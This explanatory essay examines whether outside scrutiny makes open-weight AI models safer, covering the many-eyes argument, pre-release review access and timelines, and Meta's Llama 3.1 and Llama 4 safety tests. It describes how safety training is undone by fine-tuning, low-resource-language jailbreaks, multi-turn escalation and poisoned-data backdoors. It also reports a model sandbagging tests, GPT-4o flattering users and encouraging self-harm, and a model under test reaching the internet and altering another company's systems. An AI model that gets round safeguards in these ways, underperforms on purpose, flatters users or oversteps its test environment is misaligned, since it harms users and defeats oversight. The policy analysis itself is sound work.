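# Scrutiny of open-weight AI models before and after release

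## Open weights and the many-eyes argument

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have all published such models. Supporters claim that this makes AI safer because many outsiders can examine a published model and find its flaws. Critics reply that outsiders can examine the model only after the developer has published it, and by then the developer cannot take it back.

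A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, contains billions of numbers called parameters, or weights, which together determine what text it produces in response to a given input. The developer feeds the model huge quantities of text while an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the model predicts that text well. Anyone with the resulting file and a powerful enough computer can run the model without asking permission.

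People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with its source code and a permissive licence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that Meta's Llama models come with a restrictive licence and without their training code. Most projects publish only the weights, but a few, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2 and the Swiss model Apertus, also publish their training data and code.

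With a hosted model, the alternative to open weights, the company keeps the weights on its own machines, and users send it text through a website or an API, a channel that lets other programs send requests. The company can filter what goes in and what comes out, watch for abuse, close accounts, and replace a faulty model for every user at once. It loses all of these controls over a downloaded copy. Developers sometimes publish content filters alongside their weights, but *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describes such add-ons as trivial to disable. The institute still sees some use for them against accidents and unskilled abusers.

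### Safety training, and how people get around it

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) describes several rounds of further training for Llama 3.1, each of which combined three techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with good answers. Direct preference optimization shifts the model towards the better answer in each pair it trains on. Reinforcement learning with human feedback trains the model towards answers that score well on a reward signal based on people's judgments of its answers.

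Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. It costs far less than the original training and is one of the main reasons people want weights. A hospital can adapt a general model to medical notes, for example, or a university can improve a model's command of a minority language. Fine-tuning also undoes safety training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of harmful examples is enough, and that ordinary, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training by accident. The Chinese developer Z.AI produced the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety. Researchers have tried to build safety training that resists fine-tuning, but the UK AI Security Institute reports that a few minutes of fine-tuning on dozens of examples is enough to undo current methods.

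A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer requests its safety training taught it to refuse. It needs no fine-tuning and can work on hosted models too. Some jailbreaks are simple. For example, *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a review by computer scientists at ETH Zurich, reports that researchers have had more success with harmful requests in languages that make up only a small part of a model's training data. This is probably because the model has learned enough of the language to answer but too little to recognise the request as harmful.

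Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave, for example with jailbreaks, to find its flaws. It can happen before or after release. Meta had both employees and outside specialists red-team Llama 3.1, and used their findings in its tests and fine-tuning data.

### The argument and its source

The many-eyes argument came to AI from software. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond studied how volunteers across the internet built the Linux operating system. He argued in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often* that if enough people test and help develop a program, someone will soon pin down almost every problem and someone will find the fix obvious. The more famous, less careful version is "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

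Raymond explained the slogan by arguing that every tester uses a program a little differently and brings different tools, so a bug that baffles one person may be easy for another. Testers also hardly need to coordinate with each other, so adding more of them takes little extra effort. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, corrected Raymond's first wording by pointing out that the person who finds a problem is often not the person who understands and fixes it. Torvalds thought finding it was the harder part.

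Frequent releases were a large part of why the many-eyes approach worked for Linux. Around 1991 Torvalds sometimes released more than one new version of the kernel, the core of the system, in a single day. This spread fixes quickly and, in Raymond's view, limited the damage from a bad version. Later, version numbering also let cautious users stay on a release that the developers had marked as stable. The people checking the code in Raymond's account were therefore looking at software that its author expected to replace very soon.

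Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, applied the argument to AI in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. In a passage quoted in Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*, he wrote that open models should be "significantly safer" because more people can scrutinise them, and he cited the security record of open-source software. He made this claim about unintentional harm. For intentional harm, Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta wants an open AI world* reports, he argued that larger actors with the same technology can keep smaller bad actors in check. That argument is about the balance of power rather than finding flaws. A year later Zuckerberg was more guarded, and wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*.

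The argument returned with much wider backing on 24 July 2026, in an open letter to American policymakers. NDTV Profit's *Kimi Effect?* notes that the letter appeared about a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it claimed could rival those of OpenAI and Anthropic, although the letter mentions neither Moonshot nor China. The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports that OpenAI soon added its name. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), now lists about 270 organisations, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face (the main website for sharing models), Palantir and the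 Linux Foundation, but still not Anthropic.

Most of the letter is about competition, cost and customers' control over their own technology. Two paragraphs deal with risk. The signatories write there that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas open weights let "a broad community of researchers and developers" examine models, identify vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They appeal to open-source software as proof that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". They also concede that released weights are out of the developer's hands and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They give no example of a flaw in a model that outsiders found and a developer then repaired. (Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or services to people who run open models. That doesn't make them wrong, but it is worth knowing.)

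### What has to be true for the argument to work

Openness doesn't make anything safer by itself. For many eyes to do so, four things have to happen:

- people with the necessary skill actually look;
- they find the flaws that matter, meaning those that could lead to serious harm;
- they find them in time, before somebody uses them to cause that harm;
- the fix reaches the people at risk.

Open-source software sometimes falls short on the first of these. *Model Panic*, the R Street Institute's defence of open models, gives the example of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that is very good at finding security holes. It found decades-old flaws in the operating system OpenBSD and the video software FFmpeg, whose code anyone could have read in that time. The example also gives supporters some hope, since AI may now do much of the looking. But attackers look as well, and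 Bengio and colleagues warn that they can use open-weight models to discover weaknesses in similar closed ones. On balance, they think wider access makes it more likely, though "not guaranteed", that somebody will identify a harmful flaw.

Problems are harder to find in a model than in a program. A reviewer can usually trace what a line of code does, but no one can yet read a model's behaviour off its weights in that way. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had left Google in 2023, raised this among other objections to the comparison with open-source software, and Zingg and colleagues develop it in detail. A few poisoned documents in the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains some trigger. Even publishing the data may not expose it, because there is too much to inspect closely. Outsiders cannot easily retrain the model to check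 either, since training is very expensive and the same data and code do not yield the same weights twice.

Still, outsiders who have the weights can do what a hosted model doesn't allow. They can fine-tune the model for a harmful purpose to measure how dangerous it becomes, and they can study its internal workings. The UK AI Security Institute regards full access as necessary for estimating the worst a model could do, because a tester who only types in prompts learns nothing about what happens once someone modifies the weights. Zingg and colleagues also accept that the many-eyes principle holds for the ordinary code around a model. Some models on Hugging Face, for example, have shipped with malicious loading scripts, which normal code review can catch.

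A software patch usually changes a few lines and reaches users through app stores and automatic updaters. Zingg and colleagues find no equivalent for language models. Quick repairs by further fine-tuning are unreliable and sometimes just hide the problem, while retraining from scratch costs too much to repeat for every flaw. Zingg and colleagues also point out that the person at risk may never have used the model, which I think is easy to miss in the software comparison.

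A company that runs a vulnerable web server has a strong reason to install the patch, because the company is the one at risk of being hacked. If someone uses a jailbroken model to learn how to make a biological weapon, the victims are other people, so the attacker will keep the old version.

### The timing objection

The remaining requirement is that people find the flaw in time. The timing objection is that the public can examine weights only after their release. The same is true of programs, but releasing weights commits the developer to more. Raymond's testers worked on versions that better ones would replace within days, and users who installed the new version were rid of the old bug. Developers release weights once, usually as a finished product, and nobody can recall the copies. Tse and colleagues call such releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but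 cannot close an open one.

If that is right, the public's findings come too late to affect the decision that created the risk. The many-eyes argument then gives a developer little help in deciding whether a particular model is safe to publish. That job falls to whoever tests the model before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise concludes that irreversibility makes "every pre-release action all the more important". Zingg and colleagues go further, arguing that developers must check a model's security before release on the assumption that attackers will tamper with it.

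Supporters could answer that what matters is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. If a new model can do little that others cannot, finding its flaws late does little harm. Bengio and colleagues accept this idea but caution that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. Supporters could also answer that what the public finds in one model informs the developer's tests of the next. The letter's signatories would add that a closed model's flaws may stay hidden from outsiders altogether. These answers deserve weight, but in all of them the public still examines the model only after its release. How much they help depends on how dangerous the model is and how much a late discovery can still change.

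The usual order of events looks like this, although developers skip steps and some steps overlap:

| Stage | Who can examine the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Its own staff | Change the training data or the design |
| Internal tests | Its own staff | Retrain, add safety training, delay or cancel |
| Review by chosen outsiders | Contractors, academics or auditors, on the developer's terms | The same, if the schedule allows |
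| Government testing | Public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute | The same, if the schedule allows |
| Release | Anyone who downloads the weights | Remove its own download page, while existing copies remain |
| Public testing | Anyone who has a copy | Publish a corrected version and hope that people switch |

A developer can also extend the time before release by offering the model as a hosted service first, which lets many more people probe it while the weights stay private. Z.AI did something like this with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then the company widened access through an API, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

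## How chosen outsiders review a model before release

Before release, outsiders can examine a model only if the developer lets them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that companies often commission outside assessments that no law requires. The developer therefore usually decides who sees the model, which version, for how long and what they may publish. Most published detail about these reviews concerns closed models. Developers of open-weight models can use the same process, and they have more reason to do it well because they cannot withdraw the model afterwards.

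### Invitation and contract

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company works with outside testers. OpenAI invites organisations and individual experts, who sign a non-disclosure agreement. It offers all of them payment, in money or free use of its models, though some decline it. It says payment never depends on the result. When testers want to publish, OpenAI first checks their report for confidential material and factual errors. It names three reports that it cleared: one on GPT-5 by METR, a nonprofit that tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own; one on o1 by Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour; and one on GPT-5 by Irregular, a security testing company. People outside OpenAI cannot tell how many reports, if any, it did not clear.

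The contract excerpts that OpenAI also published are stricter than the summary suggests. Testers may use their work for non-commercial research and teaching, but OpenAI must approve the text in writing before publication. OpenAI's confidential information includes any model the public cannot yet use, everything that model outputs, and whatever testers create or discover by using it. The definition also covers unreleased snapshots, which are intermediate versions saved during training. Reviewers often work on a snapshot rather than the finished product, so their results could remain confidential after the launch. Another excerpt, however, ends most of the duties after two years and exempts non-commercial research on the version that the public can use.

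A reviewer under these terms who concludes that a developer should not publish a model's weights can tell the developer, but needs written consent to tell anyone else before the release, unless a law or court order requires it. If the model is closed, the reviewer can repeat the tests on the public version and publish the results, and the company may then withdraw or repair the model. If the model is open-weight, the restriction ends only once the weights are public, when a warning can no longer prevent their release.

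### Four kinds of work

Outsiders do four different jobs before a release. OpenAI counts three of them as third-party assessment and treats red-teaming separately.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team runs its own tests on a model and draws its own conclusion about a particular ability. OpenAI arranged such evaluations of GPT-5 for hacking, deception, planning laboratory experiments, and carrying out long tasks without supervision. One test was the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Some testers used the model both with and without its safety measures, because a refusal reveals little about what the model knows. Others could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This can expose sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

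OpenAI also had a panel of specialists test ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They worked through biological scenarios they had devised, using a "helpful-only" version of the model that answers any request. They then scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. The novice score is an expert's guess, whereas an uplift study would have measured the effect by giving the model to one group of novices and withholding it from another.

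Red-teamers try to break a model's safeguards. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen) reports that Microsoft's red team spent several weeks testing versions of GPT-5 with more than 70 experts, but notes that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and so hardly independent. Red-teaming a closed model is useful because users will face the same refusals and filters as the red team. It reveals much less about an open-weight model, because users can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards, and a red team that relies on prompts alone will not learn how much work that takes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) concludes that fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make them laborious to remove.

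In a methodology review, outsiders check the developer's test design and results without running the tests themselves. OpenAI chose this kind of review for its open-weight model gpt-oss. Over several weeks it gave reviewers records of test runs and details of its own attempts to fine-tune the model for harm, and asked them for recommendations. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. OpenAI did not ask outsiders to repeat the work because, it said, few organisations outside the big AI companies have the computing infrastructure and skill to do so.

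That is a fair reason, but the reviewers still depend on the developer. They can notice that a test is too easy or that the developer stopped training too early, but they judge from the runs the developer provides. The review may also be narrow. METR (2025), one of the reviewers, looked only at whether fine-tuning could make the model highly dangerous in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and did not assess the merits of releasing the weights.

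### What reviewers are given

Charnock and colleagues found no common vocabulary for what evaluators receive, so they proposed one in January 2026. They separate access to the model, information about it, and time, because a developer may give evaluators plenty of one but little of another.

Reviewers can have one of three levels of access to the model. With *black-box* access, they can send prompts and read the answers. This may include the chain of thought, a helpful-only version, or the option of switching off the filters around the model. With *grey-box* access, they can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and can fine-tune it on their own data. *White-box* access also lets them inspect and alter everything that happens inside the model as it computes an answer, and fine-tune it towards any goal they choose. The developer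 can provide this without handing over the weights, by letting reviewers work through a controlled connection to its servers or at its offices.

Reviewers can test a model better when they have deeper access to it. A model can receive more possible prompts than anyone could try, so black-box results depend heavily on the tester's ingenuity, and Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors. Reviewers who can see the model's output probabilities can estimate how often it would give a dangerous answer without asking the same question hundreds of times. Fine-tuning brings out abilities that safety training has hidden, which gives reviewers a better idea of the worst the model could do. Directly changing the model's internal state has revealed abilities that prompting missed.

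The information reviewers receive with the model can vary just as much. It may cover the training data, the developer's deployment plans, its own tests, or its safety measures. Some developers may only assert that their tests support the same conclusions as the reviewers' tests. OpenAI, for example, once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. With fuller access, reviewers could read complete test reports and red-teaming transcripts, and search the training data under supervision.

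Charnock and colleagues combine the two scales into three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as a list of safety measures | Minor updates, or new models with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as test methods and estimates of how much hazardous material remains in the training data | Releases with a significant jump in ability |
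| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full test reports and the detailed make-up of the training data | Step-changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

Charnock and colleagues designed the levels to fit the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asks its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. The code allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, which they match to AL1, AL2 and AL3. This is their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change.

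Companies have reasons to limit reviewers' access. Grey-box access can let a reviewer work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it returns. Details of a successful attack could leak, and a dishonest reviewer could use a helpful-only model to commit a crime. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with measures used in other industries, such as accounts that expire, logs of who opened what, and legal agreements.

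For an open-weight model, much of this reluctance makes little sense, because publishing the weights will reveal the model's size and design anyway. A developer can reasonably worry about a leak before it has decided whether to publish, and it may want to protect its training data, but neither concern rules out white-box access on its own servers. The decision to publish weights should also depend on the review's results, which is one of the cases for which Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3. If a developer grants only AL1, reviewers can do less with the model than anyone who downloads it after release.

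### How long reviewers have

The Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. miclchen collected the evaluation periods that companies and evaluators have published, and few are close to that length. An AI model researched the list, and miclchen spot-checked it and advises readers to consult the original documents where accuracy matters. The entries below quote or summarise statements in developers' system cards (the safety documents published with a model) and evaluators' reports.

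| Model | Reviewer | Published period |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | Access began 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
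| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Charnock and colleagues separately report less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which agrees with the list. The two figures for o3 and o4-mini would also agree if OpenAI was counting working days. METR's work on GPT-5 comes closest to the European figure. METR received its first version on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before OpenAI released the model on 7 August. But the evaluation took three weeks, and miclchen could not establish whether METR kept its access until release day.

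These figures come only from cases where someone disclosed the review period, so they may not be typical. They don't show a steady decline. OpenAI's outside red-teamers had versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024, but their job was different from METR's.

In a week or two, evaluators can run tests they already have and find obvious weaknesses. According to Charnock and colleagues, they usually lack the time to design new tests, build the tools a model needs to show its full ability, or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. For example, Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, before the model launched on schedule on 5 February. Apollo expected that developing suitable experiments would take a long time, so it gave no formal assessment.

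Longer reviews also have drawbacks, since they occupy the developer's staff and may delay the launch. The developer may also keep changing the model during the review, so that the evaluators' conclusions apply to a version nobody will use. Freezing the model before the review starts avoids this but delays the release. Many companies would find that delay hard to justify for a closed model, since they can keep testing and repairing it after launch. The developer of an open-weight model gains more from the delay, because attackers will have unlimited time with the weights and the review is the last chance to find a problem while the developer can still keep the model private.

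### How developers test open-weight models

Every model on miclchen's list is closed. The best overall count for open-weight models comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers designed existing evaluation practices largely for closed models, and that these practices do not account for the particular risks of publishing weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches, PE1 to PE4, for open-weight models. They reviewed how developers had evaluated the open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026, which they grouped into 37 families. Only one family fulfilled all four approaches, and most (at least 19) fulfilled none.

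RAND has a stake in this subject because it runs evaluations itself, and its *Canary* project with METR develops methods for testing models before release. Stephen Casper, one of the survey's four authors, also worked on the access levels described above and led *Open Technical Problems*, so the three papers are not independent of one another. These ties don't change the count. But the four approaches are the RAND group's own proposal, and few developers could have been following them before May 2026, so the count is best read as showing that developers had not arrived at these practices by themselves.

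Casper and colleagues show in their earlier paper that people have shared thousands of text models with the safeguards deliberately removed, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Evaluators therefore need to tamper with a model themselves before they can say much about the risks of publishing it.

Which kinds of tampering are realistic depends on who the attacker is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that developers describe the attacker they have in mind before testing starts, including the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An evaluation based on a lone amateur with a weekend may correctly find little danger, but a reader may wrongly apply the result to a well-funded group with a year. Reviewers who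 get only a week are more likely to simulate the amateur.

### Can a chosen reviewer be independent?

One reason to use a small group of reviewers is that few people have the skill to judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work in a laboratory, or whether a piece of attack code would succeed against a well-defended network. These experts are often easier to reach by invitation than by publishing a model and hoping they take an interest.

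Secrecy is the other main reason. Charnock and colleagues note that detailed test records can contain information about specific pathogens or ways to get around a safeguard. A developer can share these records with a dozen people under contract and fix the fault before attackers learn of it. With open weights, this advantage is short-lived, because attackers can run the same tests on their own copies once the model is released.

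Supporters also say that chosen reviewers get deeper access. Reviewers of a closed model may see a helpful-only version or the raw chain of thought, which customers often do not get. Open weights partly reverse this difference, since anyone with a copy can fine-tune the model and inspect its internals. Chosen reviewers may still see training data and internal test results that the developer never publishes. Most importantly, they see the model earlier, when their findings can still affect the release decision.

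The company that wants to release the model picks the people who check it. It can favour reviewers who cause little trouble, and reviewers who hope to be invited back have a reason not to cause any. OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on the result removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but reviewers may still want another invitation. There is no public evidence in any of this work that a reviewer softened a finding, though the confidentiality terms would make this hard to discover.

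Outside money helps with part of this. Canary gets its main funding from a philanthropic programme, The Audacious Project, rather than from AI companies. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, says it pays for its own public evaluations and controls the findings, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. It also develops benchmarks with Nvidia, yet its tracker ranked an open-weight Nvidia model as the most vulnerable to prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the model reads. This is some reassurance that an evaluator's business relationships need not bias its results. But even a well-funded evaluator can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission or a government with the power to require access.

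Outside testers can also create risks. During security tests of Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta, the contractor Irregular configured its test environment wrongly, and the model reached the internet and altered another company's systems. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed this in August 2026, weeks after it had made the model publicly available. The breach is a reason to run tests better, not to run fewer of them, but it weakens the assumption that specialist contractors always test models safely.

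More time, deeper access and greater independence would improve these reviews but would not settle whether a model is safe. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". He did not expect any amount of investment to change this soon. That month Anthropic said that, after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that clear answers of this kind might soon be difficult or impossible to get with current methods.

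Companies with closed models can accept some of that doubt because they can monitor how people use the model and intervene. When people outside OpenAI found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm, the company restored the previous version. If OpenAI had published the updated weights, it could have advised people to stop using them, but the copies would have kept working.

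## What Meta did before releasing Llama 3 and Llama 4

Meta published the first two Llama 3 models in April 2024 and the larger Llama 3.1 family on 23 July 2024. It considered the biggest, Llama 3.1 405B (405 billion parameters), roughly as good as GPT-4. Two Meta papers dated 23 July describe the company's safety tests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers the whole project, and *CyberSecEval 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) covers hacking. All the results in the first paper come from the 3.1 models, so it doesn't document what Meta checked before publishing the April weights.

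Meta based its case that the weights were safe to publish largely on two uplift studies. Both tested whether people were better at carrying out or planning an attack with the model and the internet than with the internet alone.

### The hacking study

Wan and colleagues recruited 62 volunteers from Meta's staff. Half were experts in breaking into computer systems, and the other half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each volunteer attempted two practice attacks on Hack The Box, a service that simulates vulnerable computers. They had an hour for the first, with the internet but no AI model, and an hour for a different attack of similar difficulty, with Llama 3.1 405B as well. The researchers timed each phase of the attack, from scanning the network to gaining extra privileges on the machine, and counted how many phases each person completed.

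With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished either challenge. Novices reported that the model reduced their mental effort, while experts had mixed opinions of it.

A non-significant difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't prove the model gave no help. The study was small, and individual results varied a lot. By a standard rule of thumb, a before-and-after comparison of *n* people has an 80% chance of detecting an average change only if that change is at least 2.8/√*n* times the standard deviation of the individual changes. For 31 novices, that is about half a standard deviation, so the study could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

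Every volunteer also did the unaided attack first. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may have reused what they had just learned, which would make the model look more helpful than it was. The study could also have hidden a benefit, because some volunteers may have felt rushed when the second session ran into their meetings, and some may have let the model finish long answers because they thought the observers wanted complete output. A real attacker would have neither problem and could take much longer than an hour.

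The researchers also let the models attack a simulated network by themselves. The models found open ports efficiently but never broke in. Wan and colleagues concluded that the risk of successful autonomous attacks was low, but noted that they hadn't tried advanced prompting methods and that someone who fine-tuned the model or built better tools around it might do better.

Meta published its automated tests, so outsiders can rerun them, though checking the volunteer study would take new volunteers. Rerunning the tests is useful because the two papers' results don't always match. Both papers describe a test of whether the model will write malicious code for an attached interpreter, a tool that runs the code it receives. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a compliance rate of 10.4% for the 405B model, while Wan and colleagues give 1%. The two figures may count different things, and anyone with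 the weights and the test can look into it.

### The chemical and biological study

In the other study, Meta gave teams of two people six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control teams could use the internet. The rest could also use Llama 3.1, which Meta had connected to web search, tools for running code and a collection of hundreds of relevant scientific papers.

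Each plan had to cover obtaining the agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it. Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored the plans on qualities such as scientific accuracy and the chance of avoiding detection. To reduce individual bias, they used a Delphi process, in which experts score separately and then revise their scores after seeing the group's. Meta then combined the scores for the four stages into one.

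The teams with Llama did not do significantly better than the teams without it. This was also true when Meta looked separately at the 70B and 405B models, and at chemical and biological attacks. Meta concluded that releasing the models had a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

This study was better designed than the hacking study. It had a separate control group, so nobody could carry over lessons from an earlier session, and a preliminary study helped Meta choose the sample size. The model also had tools that a serious attacker might add. But Meta's account doesn't give the number of teams, their average scores or the margins of error, so readers can't calculate how large a benefit the study might have missed, as they can for the hacking study. A written plan also can't show whether a model would help somebody succeed in a laboratory.

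Meta designed the study with specialists in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, and its announcement of the release mentions help from external experts. Neither document's account of the study names them or explains what they were free to publish. Meta says it checked the results with specialists before reaching its conclusion, but readers have only Meta's account of what they thought. Wan and colleagues mention no outside experts in their description of the hacking study, and the volunteers in that study were Meta employees.

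Meta said it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" from Llama 3.1 405B for either kind of risk. For chemical and biological weapons, it specified that it meant uplift over the internet. This is a demanding comparison because it counts Llama's help as uplift even if people could already have got the same help from another chatbot. If Llama had been more helpful than the internet, Meta could still have argued that its marginal risk was small because similar models were available.

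### Did Meta test the model without its safety training?

The most important objection to these tests came three days after the release, in the Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024). The Center, an American advocacy group that wanted the government to license the most powerful models, called Meta's testing "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". "As far as we can tell", it wrote, Meta had tested only the version with the safety training intact. It pointed out that researchers had removed Llama 2's safety training for only $200.

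The Center was wrong about one of the tests. Wan and colleagues tested a helpful-only version of Llama 3.1 on spear-phishing, in which an attacker writes personalised messages to trick a particular person into, say, installing malware. The model tried to deceive 250 victims simulated by another language model. Human graders rated the persuasiveness of a small sample of its attempts at 2.62 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo. Wan and colleagues judged that Llama was unlikely to add to the danger from models already available.

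For the two uplift studies, however, neither paper states which version the participants used. The Center was correct in its narrower claim that it saw no evidence of any test of whether the model could help with biological weapons once someone had removed its safeguards. Meta may have used a helpful-only model for the biological weapons study too, but it did not say so.

The missing detail affects how to interpret the result. If the model refused to help some teams, those refusals may be part of why their plans were no better than the control group's, and an attacker with the weights could remove the refusals. If the teams had a helpful-only model, the same result would be much better evidence that publishing the weights was safe.

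The Center understated the problem in one respect. Along with the finished models, Meta published the pre-trained versions, which had not been through safety training. Someone who wants a model without refusals can start from one of these and has no safety training to remove. A pre-trained model is poor at following instructions, but fine-tuning can improve this.

Most of the protection Meta offered also depended on the cooperation of whoever runs the model. Wan and colleagues recommended that companies hosting Llama 3.1 filter requests and answers with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta released alongside it. In Meta's English-language tests, filtering both cut harmful answers by 86% and roughly doubled the number of harmless requests refused.

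Meta's red team concentrated on prompts, which it thought more realistic than other attacks, so its findings are of little use for judging what fine-tuning could do. It found that harmful answers were more common in long conversations than after a single request, for instance when a user started with something innocent and asked for slightly more each time. Some early versions, when asked to use several tools at once, also used all of them even if one of the requests was harmful.

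An attacker can make even a helpful-only model more dangerous by training it further on material about the harm they intend. OpenAI tried to measure the effect of such training before it released gpt-oss in 2025.

### Less detail for a more capable model

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. It described their safety tests in a model card, a short document that accompanies the weights. NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* (2025) reproduces the card, which lists three critical risk areas: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials; child safety; and cyberattacks. The table compares what Meta disclosed about the two generations.

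| | Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Llama 4 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Uplift study with 62 volunteers, and automated tests with scores | Automated tests, with a one-sentence conclusion and no scores |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Uplift study, with its design and overall result but no sample size or scores | "Expert-designed" and other tests, with no design, scores or conclusion |
| Experts | Internal and external, unnamed | "Subject-matter experts", unnamed, with no mention of whether they were external |
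| Version without safety training | Used for phishing, not stated for the uplift studies | Not stated |

Meta concluded in its Llama 4 model card, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, that the models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". This conclusion is missing from NVIDIA's copy of the card. It is a weaker claim than Meta's 2024 statement that its model gave attackers no meaningful help, because a model could help many small-time criminals without enabling a catastrophe.

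Meta could not rely on the 2024 studies alone, because Llama 4 was more capable. According to its model card, Llama 4 Maverick scored 69.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 43.4% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, while Llama 3.1 405B scored 49.0% and 27.7%. Neither test measures whether a model can help somebody plan an attack. But an attacker would want a model that knows science and programs well, so these gains were a good reason to repeat the uplift studies, and the card mentions no such studies for Llama 4.

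Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores AI companies on how much they disclose. For Llama 4, Meta got no points for disclosing which outside organisations evaluated the model before release, how many outside parties it had contracted to assess risks, or the results of its risk tests. The scores don't measure whether this work took place. A company can get the point for outside evaluators by stating that it had none. Meta may have had outside reviewers for Llama 4, but it neither named any nor said it had none.

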